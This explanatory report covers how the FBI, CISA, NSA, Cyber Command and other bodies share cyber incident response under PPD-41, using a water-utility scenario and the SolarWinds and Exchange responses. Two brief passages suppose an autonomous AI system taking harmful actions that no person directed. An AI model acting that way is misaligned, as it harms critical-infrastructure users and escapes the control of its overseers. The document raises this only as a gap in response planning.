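# Overlapping agency roles in major cyber incident response

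## Who responds to a major cyberattack, and why do their jobs overlap?

A cyber incident is an event on or through a computer network that harms or threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Someone may read information they should not see, alter it, or stop its owner from using it. When a large incident hits the United States, no single agency runs the whole response. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates who is responsible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the victim recover. Intelligence agencies and the military work on the foreign side, and the victim, often a private company, does much of the repair with specialists it hires.

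The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016) gives each main job in the response a lead agency. Lisa Monaco, then the president's homeland security adviser, hoped it would help answer a question that companies and citizens asked too often: "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?" MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported her remarks and noted that a hearing the same month had shown that many small businesses did not know whom to turn to first.

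Several government bodies respond to a major cyberattack, and their jobs overlap because one break-in can be a crime, a disruption of a public service, espionage and a military threat all at once. Congress and successive presidents created a different body for each of those problems.

### The agencies and the laws behind them

The FBI's authority over hacking comes from criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* makes it a federal offence to break into other people's computers and gives the FBI primary authority over cases that involve espionage, foreign counterintelligence or defence secrets. It also lets the Secret Service investigate computer crimes, so the two agencies' roles overlap even within criminal law. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, describes how FBI agents trace intrusions to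 the people responsible, disrupt them, try to freeze stolen money, and warn victims who are unaware of the attack.

CISA works under homeland security law. Its teams help victims restore services, find traces of the intruder and close weaknesses. The U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center* provides for this help "upon request", so outside the federal government, CISA's responders come when a victim invites them. CISA's director can issue subpoenas, but only to identify the owner of a vulnerable internet-connected device related to critical infrastructure when CISA cannot otherwise do so, and for no more than 20 devices at a time. CISA has more authority over civilian federal agencies, which must carry out its emergency directives.

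The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems. It operates under intelligence law, chiefly Title 50 of the U.S. Code and Executive Order 12333. In a cyberattack, the NSA mainly contributes foreign intelligence, such as which servers a foreign hacking unit uses.

U.S. Cyber Command is a military command whose authority comes from military law, Title 10. Its principal mission, under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022), is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate military cyberspace planning and operations". It defends military networks, supports other commanders and acts against hackers overseas. According to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), its teams carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025 to hunt for intruders on other countries'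 networks at those countries' invitation. At home its role is narrower. It runs the response on the military's own networks, but the Pentagon normally helps a civilian victim only when a lead agency asks or the president orders it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies. During an incident, its staff try to combine the information each agency holds into one picture of the threat. They also press for versions of secret reports that people without clearances can read. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the current director, was due in late November 2026 to run that office as well for an interim period.

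Sector agencies and private firms also respond. Each sector agency is responsible for one part of critical infrastructure: Energy for the power grid, Treasury for banks, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. Its staff know how a substation or a treatment plant works, which an FBI agent may not. Private incident-response firms work under contract with the victim to examine the machines, remove the intruder and rebuild. CISA may also add private specialists to its own teams if the victim agrees.

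These jobs overlap even on paper. PPD-41 puts attribution, or establishing who caused an incident, on the FBI's side of the response, but Congress also listed it in CISA's statute among the kinds of help CISA may give a victim. Both agencies notify victims who are unaware of a break-in and look for other organisations at risk. The FBI focuses on the culprit, but it can also help victims recover by giving them tools to unlock their files.

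### One officer at the head of two agencies

One officer, currently Army General Joshua Rudd, heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known in the field as the "dual hat". It dates back to the creation of Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered in 2009. The NSA at first lent the command staff, equipment and money.

Having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command matters for incident response because spying on a hacker and stopping a hacker often require opposite choices. For example, Cyber Command may want to disable a foreign server that the NSA has been secretly monitoring. A shared chief can settle the dispute, while separate chiefs would have to take it to the Secretary of Defense or the White House. Rudd argues that holding both posts lets him decide as quickly as operations require.

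Critics object to having one person lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. Some people in the intelligence world believe Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, and others dislike having a uniformed officer in charge of the world's largest spy agency, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Donald Trump tried and failed to split the posts at the end of his first term, and his second administration has kept them together. The 2026 defence law bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the Cyber Command chief's responsibilities, which in effect preserves the dual role, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*.

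The evidence for the dual hat, in which one person leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, is weaker than officials' confidence in it suggests. A 2022 study concluded that separate leaders would make national defence costlier and less decisive. But the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence sponsored that study, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the conclusion from General Timothy Haugh, who held both jobs until April 2025. The primer suggests that Congress could order a study from outside the two departments, which seems fair. The NSA is also reorganising, and Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, found that it was still unclear how this would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

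### Whose network is it?

Private companies own most of the networks that a serious attacker would want to enter, so government responders usually begin by asking permission. Because the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches, FBI agents who want to copy a company's servers need the owner's consent or, in most cases, a warrant. Agents may also watch an intruder's traffic live if the network's owner authorises it, but otherwise they generally need a court order. CISA's responders are not law enforcement officers and rely on the owner's invitation.

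The NSA and Cyber Command are even less directly involved, because both exist mainly to act against foreign targets. This leaves a gap that attackers know about. Rudd told senators that foreign hackers frequently work through American networks without the owners' knowledge. The NSA may follow a hacking unit across servers in three countries, then lose track of it when the unit rents a machine in Ohio. Cyber Command partly fills the gap with a voluntary programme in which it exchanges information with more than a hundred companies.

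Consent gives the victim considerable power over the response. An owner can call only the FBI, only CISA, or neither and hire a private firm, though reporting duties in law or contract may limit that last choice. CISA states in its draft plan that victims outside the federal government have the primary responsibility for leading and paying for their own response. Some owners hesitate to seek help because their lawyers worry about lawsuits and about regulators who might later read what the company tells a helper.

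### A break-in at a water utility

These roles can conflict even when everyone is doing their job properly. Suppose a water utility discovers that someone has been logging in at night with an engineer's password. The intruder has copied files from the billing computers and looked at the computers that control chlorine dosing, but has changed nothing there. The manager calls the FBI and CISA on the same morning.

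The FBI agents want evidence. They would like to copy the disks and the working memory, which is lost when a machine restarts. They might also prefer to leave the intruder alone for a few days and watch, which could show where he connects from and which other utilities he has entered.

CISA's team wants to remove the intruder by disconnecting the dosing system, changing every password and rebuilding the infected machines. Each step would destroy some of the evidence and alert the intruder that someone has found him.

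An NSA analyst recognises the address the intruder connects from. It belongs to a foreign military unit whose servers the NSA has been reading for a year. A full list of those servers would be very useful to the utility and to every other utility in the country. But if forty utilities block the same addresses overnight, the unit will guess why and move to new servers, and the NSA will no longer be able to see what it plans next. So the intelligence agencies want to withhold the list, or to release a vaguer version after a review that takes time.

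All three aims are legitimate, and they protect different people. CISA focuses on this town, the FBI on the intruder's other victims, and the NSA on people the same unit has not attacked yet. The Obama administration's directive, PPD-41, requires responders to balance the needs of investigators and national security, public health and safety, and a quick return to normal operations, but it sets no order of priority among them. Congress evidently saw that these aims can conflict, because it requires CISA to coordinate even its small subpoena power with the Justice Department and the FBI, expressly to avoid interfering with investigations.

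The conflict has limits, though. If the intruder had started to change the chlorine dose, hardly anyone would argue for watching him. CISA's team also needs evidence, because throwing an intruder off three machines when he controls five mostly just warns him. The aims conflict most when the intruder is a patient spy who has broken nothing. The manager, a fourth party with a say in the decision, has to supply water and may unplug everything before either agency has sent anyone.

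Ownership also affects when CISA can help. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, CISA gives warnings and crisis support to state and local governments "as appropriate", but to private owners of critical systems "upon request". CISA can therefore offer this help unasked to a town that owns its utility, while a company that owns one has to ask.

### Waste or backup?

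People who study or run these arrangements tend to fall into two camps, and the first sees overlap as waste. In the middle of a crisis, the water manager has to explain the same facts to the FBI, CISA, the EPA and his own contractor. He could have reported the break-in through a CISA web form, an FBI field office, the FBI's online crime centre or his sector agency, and he cannot be sure that a report to one reaches the others. Responsibility is also unclear, because if a warning never reached him, each agency can reasonably say that it thought another had sent it. PPD-41 did not remove this difficulty, since every agency kept its own legal powers and control of its own staff.

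The second camp sees overlap as backup and a check on power. If the FBI and CISA each miss one serious intrusion in five, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same intrusion only once in 25 cases. But their misses may be related, because both agencies often depend on a victim to notice and report an intrusion, and one that the victim never notices can escape them both. Backup is most useful when organizations have different sources of information, such as foreign servers for the NSA and customers' machines for a private firm.

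Backup also matters more when one agency is weak. In October, CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A month later, the administration was still looking for a permanent leader for the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

Dividing these roles also limits the power of any one agency, which is a separate argument from efficiency. A single body that could read foreign communications, search American companies, prosecute people and conduct military attacks would coordinate its work easily, but few Americans would want it on their networks. Because the legal powers are separate, a company can accept help from CISA without letting in a spy agency, and the FBI needs a judge's approval to search an unwilling owner's systems.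 Some of the friction in the water utility case comes from these protections, so removing all of it would mean removing them too.

If overlap between agencies is mostly waste, incidents since 2016 should include victims who received conflicting instructions and agencies that failed to pass on warnings others needed. If it is mostly useful backup, they should include intrusions that one agency missed and another caught. The evidence comes from SolarWinds, an espionage campaign carried out through a software update; Colonial Pipeline, a ransomware attack that interrupted fuel supplies; Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone companies; and the defence of the 2018 and 2020 elections. Worms and faulty software updates pose a further problem, because damage can spread in minutes while agencies need hours to convene.

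An autonomous AI incident, in which an AI system takes harmful actions that no person directed, would move at that speed, and the FBI might have no culprit to find. Agencies' roles in such an incident are far from settled. The White House's new AI task force does not include CISA, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

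## What does PPD-41 tell each agency to do?

President Obama approved PPD-41 on 26 July 2016, together with an annex that sets out who sits on each coordinating body. Parts of the directive cover every cyber incident, but its provisions for lead agencies and special coordinating bodies apply only to incidents that meet its definition of "significant".

The Obama administration's PPD-41 defines a cyber incident broadly. The definition covers threats to physical equipment controlled by computers, such as a chlorine pump, as well as to data, such as a billing file. It may also include a software flaw that nobody has exploited yet. It does not mention an attacker or a motive, and the preamble lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature among the dangers to networks. A botched software update or a malfunctioning program can therefore qualify on the same terms as a foreign spy's intrusion.

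A significant cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone. Under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive*, an incident on federal networks that meets the threshold for a "major incident" under the federal information-security law is also automatically a significant cyber incident.

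Five principles apply to every response. Two of them, that everyone shares responsibility and that the government should match its effort to the risk, impose few constraints. The principle of unity of effort requires whichever agency first learns of an incident to notify the other relevant agencies rapidly, so a water manager's report to the FBI should also reach CISA. The principle of respect for victims requires responders to protect a victim's private information and generally to defer to the victim on notifying other affected firms and the public. That makes it easier for a company to ask for help, but other companies may not get an early warning. The last principle is that responders should help the victim recover while balancing investigation, safety and normal service. It doesn't rank the three, which made the water utility case difficult.

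### Three lines of effort, and a fourth

PPD-41 has federal agencies work on three "lines of effort" at the same time. One of these, threat response, covers investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, identifying who is responsible, linking related incidents, finding other victims, and looking for chances to disrupt the attackers. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, where more than 20 law enforcement, intelligence and military agencies pool their investigations. PPD-41 gives the FBI this role because in a significant incident it will often be at least possible that a foreign state is involved.

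Asset response means giving victims technical help, closing weaknesses, and working out who else is exposed and whether a failure could spread through a region or industry. Homeland Security leads this work through an operations centre that is now part of CISA. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combines the agencies' information, identifies gaps in what they know, and helps other agencies find ways to weaken the adversary.

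Some of the overlap is deliberate. The directive lists tasks that threat and asset responders share, such as talking to the victim to understand what happened, explaining what federal help is available, and passing on what they learn. It designates lead agencies only for significant incidents. In smaller ones, agencies still pursue all three lines of effort under their ordinary powers, but without a formal lead for any of them.

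When a federal agency is the victim, it takes on a fourth line of effort, which covers keeping its own operations going, protecting people's privacy, managing legal liability, and dealing with staff, the press and Congress. A private victim does this work for itself, and the government normally only keeps informed. The White House's *FACT SHEET Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) says these activities may well matter most to the victim.

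Federal agencies that are attacked keep a lot of control. If an intrusion at a department disrupts services to the public, that department decides when it is safe to switch the affected system back on. The White House budget office and the leads for threat and asset response must give it a joint written recommendation before it decides. The usual arrangement does not apply to military and intelligence networks. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does so on the intelligence agencies' networks.

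### Where the agencies meet

Coordination happens at three levels. The highest is the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that develops policy on significant incidents, settles disputes that lower bodies cannot, plans public messaging, and sends options to more senior committees of the National Security Council. Its usual members are the Departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, along with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the FBI and its task force, the Secret Service, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The chair can also invite the Federal Communications Commission, which decides whether taking part is consistent with its legal obligations. The annex gives the chair to the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor", and the coordinator post no longer exists.

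The coordination group sits below the Cyber Response Group, and agencies assemble it for one significant incident. It normally consists of the three lead agencies and the sector agency for any industry affected. Other agencies, states, foreign governments and companies may join. Members agree on priorities, share intelligence, make sure no relevant agency is missing, and try to keep public statements consistent. If the incident also has physical effects, such as a blackout, the group must combine with the body managing those effects. It dissolves once the response no longer needs more than one agency's resources or the agencies' special procedures. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, due within 30 days.

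At the lowest level, FBI and CISA field office staff must coordinate with each other and with the victim, and they may work from the victim's premises. The directive covers this level in two sentences, though it is the part of the arrangement a victim would see.

### What brings a coordination group into being

A group can form only for a significant incident, and there are exactly five ways for that to happen:

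1. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries sit, directs it.
2. The Deputies Committee, one rung down, directs it.
3. The Cyber Response Group directs it.
4. Two or more agencies that generally take part in the Cyber Response Group, including the relevant sector agencies, request it.
5. The incident affects a critical infrastructure company or operator on a list kept by the Secretary of Homeland Security, covering those where a cyber incident could reasonably cause catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, economic security or national security.

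In PPD-41 as Obama signed it, only the Homeland Security list works automatically. CISA's 2024 draft revision of the national response plan describes that route as a determination by the Secretary, which would make it discretionary.

An incident can therefore be significant without producing a group. The fact sheet says agencies "will form" a group in a significant incident, but the 2016 version of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* says "may form", which fits the list of triggers better. Neither a victim nor a governor can convene a group, but they can tell the agencies how serious they think the incident is and hope that two of them agree.

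### The severity scale

The White House published a six-level severity scale with the directive so that agencies would describe incidents in the same terms. Incidents at Level 3 or above count as significant.

| Level | Name | What officials expect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | An unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Routine |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect people's health or safety, the country's security, economy or foreign relations, civil liberties, or public confidence | Routine |
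| 2 | Medium | May affect one of these | Routine, though the 2024 draft plan would start to apply |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these | Significant |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on one of these, other than public confidence | Significant |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, the security of the national government or American lives | Significant |

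Public confidence drops off the list at level 4, so under the wording, an attack that only frightened voters could reach level 3 at most. The levels also run in the opposite direction from the federal disaster scale, where level 1 is the worst, which could confuse emergency managers when an incident is both digital and physical.

According to CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, officials place an incident on the scale based on its scope and impact, observed actions, and intended consequence. Observed actions range from preparation, to engagement with a target, to presence in its network, to an actual effect.

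In the water utility example, responders know about one town on the first morning. The foreign military unit has copied files there but has not tampered with the water, and its purpose is unclear. The fair rating is level 2, because the intrusion may affect public health. At that level the incident is not significant, so PPD-41 assigns no lead agencies and nobody can form a coordination group.

Two days later the FBI finds the same unit inside 40 utilities that together serve six million people. The water is still fine everywhere, but related incidents count together, and a foreign military with access to the chlorine controls in 40 towns seems likely to do demonstrable harm to national security. Most officials would probably now say level 3, at which point the EPA and Homeland Security could request a group. An official who believed that the unit was only collecting information could still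 defend level 2, because the scale doesn't settle whether "may" has become "likely". The special coordination procedures are available only if officials decide that it has.

If the unit then shut down treatment in several towns and left residents boiling their water for a week, level 4 would fit. If it started raising chlorine to dangerous levels, even in one town, the incident would arguably go straight to level 5, since the wording covers an imminent threat to American lives and sets no minimum number.

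CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticized PPD-41 for drawing no important distinctions between types of incident and giving no standard method for ranking them. CISA's draft more or less accepts the second point and presents the scale as a qualitative baseline for discussion. Several sector agencies have since written their own versions, which probably helps within an industry but may make comparisons between industries harder.

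Under the 2016 plan, the three lead agencies' centres assess an incident's severity jointly. Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group would have to reach consensus, and the National Security Council would decide if they could not. This would give the rating more authority but require a larger meeting to settle it. The criterion of intended consequence is also hard to apply when nobody intended the outcome, as with a faulty update or an AI system acting without direction.

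### What the directive leaves out

Under PPD-41, each agency stays in charge of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. A lead agency cannot give orders to another agency, even one in the same coordination group. A lead's listed duties are to coordinate, to make sure its work fits with the other agencies' work, and to recommend that the Cyber Response Group find more resources.

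If the FBI wants to watch the intruder in a water system for three more days and CISA wants the intruder out tonight, neither can overrule the other. The dispute goes to the Cyber Response Group and then, if necessary, to the Deputies Committee, the Principals Committee and the president. PPD-41 gives neither agency the final say partly because a president cannot use a directive to hand one agency's statutory powers to another. Obama could probably still have told agency heads to defer to one lead on particular questions, such as when to evict an intruder, but he left those questions to negotiation.

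Cyber Command has no lead role, and neither the directive nor the annex names it. The Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and the NSA represent the Pentagon. The 2024 draft names Cyber Command but gives it a lead role only on the Pentagon's own network. If Cyber Command disables a foreign server during a domestic incident, the FBI is still responsible for coordinating threat response, but it has no authority over Cyber Command's personnel.

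Private firms do not have to take part in this arrangement. Obama addressed the directive to federal agencies, and CISA describes its draft plan as voluntary for everyone else. Joining a coordination group is also voluntary, but CISA's *NCIRP FAQ* (2023) limits seats to organisations with significant jurisdiction, capability or authority over the specific incident, which may exclude some that are contributing resources. Under the 2016 plan, a company's representative should be able to approve a joint plan of action and commit the company's resources to it. The plan also acknowledges that the large technology firms whose products underlie the internet are often best placed to help with a national-scale response. The government depends on those firms' cooperation, which PPD-41 gives it no power to compel.

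The directive also sets no deadlines for agencies to convene or act during an incident. An agency that learns of an incident must notify others "rapidly", and a recommendation about restarting a system must be "timely". The deadlines in the annex all concern preparation or paperwork: 90 days to write internal procedures, 180 days to submit a national response plan, and 30 days to review a coordination group after it dissolves. Leaving out response deadlines was defensible for espionage cases, which can take months to investigate, but much less so for damage that spreads between machines by itself.

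### The machinery in 2026

PPD-41 still appears to be in force. No amendment or replacement is publicly known, and CISA built its 2024 draft plan around it. Presidents can keep national security directives secret, so an undisclosed change is possible, but it would be of little use to companies that need to know whom to call.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts the directive into practice, dates from 2016, before CISA or the National Cyber Director existed. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy ordered a revision, and more than 150 experts from 66 organisations worked on it, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*. CISA published a draft in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. In August 2025, CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still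 offered only the draft. No final version seems to have followed, so in late 2026 responders are officially still working from the 2016 plan.

Agencies can adopt the better ideas in the draft revision without publishing it, so its unfinished state matters less than it might. The draft would still clear up some confusion, because it names CISA as the lead for asset response, sets out which body makes each decision, and explains how the plan fits with the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which was passed after PPD-41. Under that law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, can declare a "significant incident", which opens a special fund and puts CISA in charge of coordinating federal asset response. The declaration lasts 120 days unless the Secretary renews it or ends it early. It is separate from the finding that an incident is a "significant cyber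 incident" under PPD-41, and it also requires that the resources otherwise available are likely to be insufficient, so an incident could easily meet one test and fail the other.

The annex also required every agency that regularly sits on the Cyber Response Group to keep enough standing capacity for its role, and to prepare a trained senior executive, staff and facilities for incidents that exceed that capacity. At least two of the three lead agencies probably no longer meet that standard.

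Intelligence support has changed the most. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would shrink her office (ODNI) by more than 40 per cent by the end of September, Defense One (2025) reported. The cuts included the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, through which PPD-41 directs the office to do its incident work. In a fact sheet, ODNI described the change as "refocusing" the centre's functions and moving its core expertise into two other parts of the organisation. ABC News, in 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, described it as dissolving the centre.

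A warning carried by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that eliminating the centre could return the country to the divided intelligence of the years before the September 11 attacks seems overdrawn. The 2016 plan listed seven federal cybersecurity centres, several of which share information daily, and Gabbard planned to move the centre's functions rather than abandon them. But this centre was the one specifically assigned to combine every agency's intelligence on an incident, and it is unclear how much of that capability remains in late 2026. PPD-41 makes the whole office the lead, so the office keeps its legal duty even if the centre closes.

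CISA is still rebuilding after its staffing cuts. In October 2026 it published a four-year strategy, which Geller (2026) described as optimistic in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. DiMolfetta reported that the strategy includes a yearlong schedule for reviewing what the agency can do. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, the acting director, has said that about 400 candidates are going through hiring or security clearance and that he plans at least 600 more hires. Adding about a thousand people would be a serious effort, but candidates waiting for clearance cannot help a water utility this winter, and the totals do not show how many would be incident responders. Mike LoSapio, the Palantir security executive whom Trump nominated as permanent director, faces opposition from both parties.

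The FBI remains the lead for threat response, but it is not publicly clear how many cyber investigators it could spare for a major incident in 2026. With intelligence support reorganised and CISA short of staff, more of the early work could fall to the FBI, whose agents' first job is to find out who was responsible for the incident.

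## How did the agencies divide the work in SolarWinds?

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells Orion, software organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company, hid a back door in Orion's updates, and used it to read the files and email of federal agencies and private firms. PPD-41 suits this kind of case better than most, because the intruders were stealing information rather than damaging systems, and the agencies had time to negotiate. They divided the work roughly as the directive prescribes, although none of them had detected the intrusion themselves.

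### How FireEye found the back door

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published two dates for the break-in at SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) gives September 2019. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) gives a date as early as January 2019, based on a statement by the company's chief executive. The intruders tested whether they could insert harmless code into Orion before they added the back door. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the altered updates to nearly 18,000 customers between March and June 2020.

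Most of those customers seem to have suffered no further harm. The intruders picked a small number to spy on, stole credentials that let them log in as ordinary staff, and targeted email and documents.

In November 2020, FireEye, a security firm that investigates break-ins for clients, discovered an intruder in its own network. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that almost 100 investigators followed every lead and still could not tell how the intruder had got in. The earliest trace was on a SolarWinds server, so they took apart the Orion update, all 18,000 files and more than a million lines of low-level code, and found the back door in December. It did nothing for 11 days after installation, so that nobody would connect its first signal with the update. It also switched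 off any of nearly 50 security products it found running on the machine.

Very few victims could have assigned 100 experienced investigators to something odd in their own network. By November, the intruders had been able to enter customers' systems for about eight months and had been inside SolarWinds itself for between 14 and 22 months.

FireEye announced the breach publicly, though it was not required to. Mandia testified that the firm spoke to law enforcement and the intelligence agencies immediately and warned its government customers before going public. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, wondered whether the government would still not know about the intrusion if FireEye had missed it or kept quiet.

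### The response in December 2020

On Sunday 13 December, CISA issued an emergency directive, *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* (2020), which told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products and report by noon on Monday that they had done so. It was the fifth such directive (CISA, 2020) and the quickest federal step in the response. CISA issued it under its own statutory powers, not under PPD-41. Private customers received the same warning, but only as advice.

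Private firms did much of the early containment, or stopping the incident from spreading. Microsoft and several partners redirected traffic away from the internet domain the intruders used to control the back door. This made the back door useless but couldn't remove intruders who had already stolen passwords.

Microsoft also identified about 60 of its own customers among the victims, some of them federal agencies. Brad Smith, the company's president, told senators that its contracts forbade it to tell one part of the government about a break-in at another, so its staff had to ask each agency to pass on the news. Smith said the agencies did so quickly. But PPD-41's duty to notify others applies only to agencies, and Microsoft, which knew more than any of them, was not free to share what it knew.

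On 16 December the National Security Council activated a coordination group of the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with support from the NSA. The four agencies called the intruder "likely Russian in origin" in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued on 5 January. The government formally attributed the intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April. Agencies could disconnect Orion without knowing who the intruder was, so the slow attribution did not delay that step.

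According to the Justice Department, the FBI and CISA kept to their PPD-41 roles inside the group. The FBI's most useful contribution was probably working out which organisations the intruders had actually targeted. With the Justice Department, it narrowed a worst case of 16,800 organisations outside government to fewer than 100, according to the White House, so agents could concentrate on those. CISA and the NSA published technical advisories on the intruders' methods, and the NSA also advised the armed forces and defence contractors.

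The White House's list of the group's achievements does not mention the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, although the office led intelligence support. Press statements seldom cover intelligence work, so the omission is weak evidence that the office did little. Still, outsiders have almost nothing to judge its contribution by.

In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, as Fox (2021) reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. About 30 per cent of the victims had no link to SolarWinds, according to a Wall Street Journal report that senators raised at the hearing. Mandia said that the intruders' most common alternative was to try passwords that had leaked from other companies. Switching off Orion did not help victims they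 had reached that way.

The nine agencies did much of the clean-up themselves, as federal victims are expected to under PPD-41. The White House gave each agency four weeks to complete a set of tasks, then required an independent check that the intruders were gone.

### Who was in charge?

On 9 February 2021 Warner and Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, wrote to the heads of the four agencies to complain of a "disjointed and disorganized response" (*Warner & Rubio Urge DNI, NSA, FBI, and CISA*, Senator Mark Warner's office, 2021). They warned that tasks outside every agency's central role were likely to be missed. They pointed out that PPD-41 lets the members of a coordination group agree to shift operational control of their staff and equipment, and they urged the four agencies to make such an agreement and choose a leader.

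The senators had a point about the lack of a commander, but they did not name any task left undone, so it is hard to tell how much harm the loose structure had caused by then.

A day later the White House confirmed that Neuberger was leading the response. The administration maintained that she had been doing so all along, although nobody had said so publicly (Pomerleau, 2021, *White House names leader for SolarWinds hack response after criticism*). If so, eight weeks after the group formed, the two senators who oversee the intelligence agencies did not know who was in charge. The change of president on 20 January probably explains part of the confusion.

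Warner and Rubio welcomed the news, but they had wanted the agencies to hand real control to one leader. Neuberger could convene the agencies' deputy heads from the White House and press them to agree, but nothing in the public announcements gave her command of the agencies' staff. Congress had created the post of National Cyber Director weeks earlier, but nobody yet held it.

### Microsoft Exchange, three months later

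Exchange is Microsoft's email server software, which many organisations run on their own machines. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in it, and released a patch. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Once the patch was public, other groups learned how to use the flaws too. In SolarWinds, responders had looked for a few carefully chosen victims. Now they had to protect thousands of servers that any competent criminal might break into. Officials estimated that owners had only hours to patch.

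The White House formed a second coordination group within ten days and, for the first time, invited private companies to join. An official acknowledged in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) that the rules had always allowed this. The new group worked differently, holding its calls unclassified by default, with arrangements for bringing companies into secret discussions when necessary. Companies attended their first leadership meeting on 15 March, two days before the White House's *Statements by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) described it.

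Microsoft produced a tool that let owners patch and clean a server with one click, and CISA worked out a way to track how many vulnerable servers remained exposed. The White House credits the companies' involvement with speeding up the tool. Although it was judging its own initiative, the claim is plausible because Microsoft understood the software and the agencies did not have to pass its knowledge through a classified process. Success was also easier to measure than in SolarWinds, where nobody could count the spies who had not been discovered.

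Patching did not remove the web shells that the hackers had installed. A web shell is a small script that lets an intruder run commands on a server remotely. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of March. On 13 April the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to remove those left by one early hacking group. Agents copied each web shell, then used it to make the server delete only that file. They did not patch the servers or look for anything else the hackers had left.

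According to SecurityWeek, the FBI deleted the files without the owners' knowledge. It then tried to notify the owners by email, and where it had no address, it asked their internet providers to pass the message on. The law firm Morrison Foerster called the operation novel in *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group's Malicious Code*.

CISA would normally remove an intruder's tools from a victim's machine, but many of these owners did not know they had been compromised, so they could not invite CISA in. The FBI could go to a judge instead. A critic could fairly object that agents altered private property before its owners had any chance to refuse. The best reply is that the command deleted a single known file that gave foreign hackers control of the machine. This route was slow, with the announcement coming six weeks after Microsoft's, so it would be of limited use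 against damage that spreads within hours.

On 19 April the White House stood down both coordination groups and left the remaining work to ordinary procedures.

### What the auditors found

GAO's January 2022 review covers both incidents. Its staff read response plans, joint statements and guidance, analysed the agencies' incident and after-action reports, and interviewed officials. The review describes the response rather than testing it. Jennifer Franks, the GAO director responsible, told Federal News Network that her team had not examined the forensic details and had made no new recommendations.

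Officials told the auditors that working with private firms made the response more efficient and that having one forum for discussion improved coordination. When an interviewer asked whether the agencies had avoided getting in each other's way and sending conflicting signals, Franks replied "Absolutely" and described CISA as the voice everyone else looked to.

GAO's account and Warner and Rubio's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The senators were reacting to briefings in the middle of the response, and GAO relied heavily on what the agencies reported about themselves months later. Victims may have heard one consistent message from CISA while the agencies had trouble sharing information with each other.

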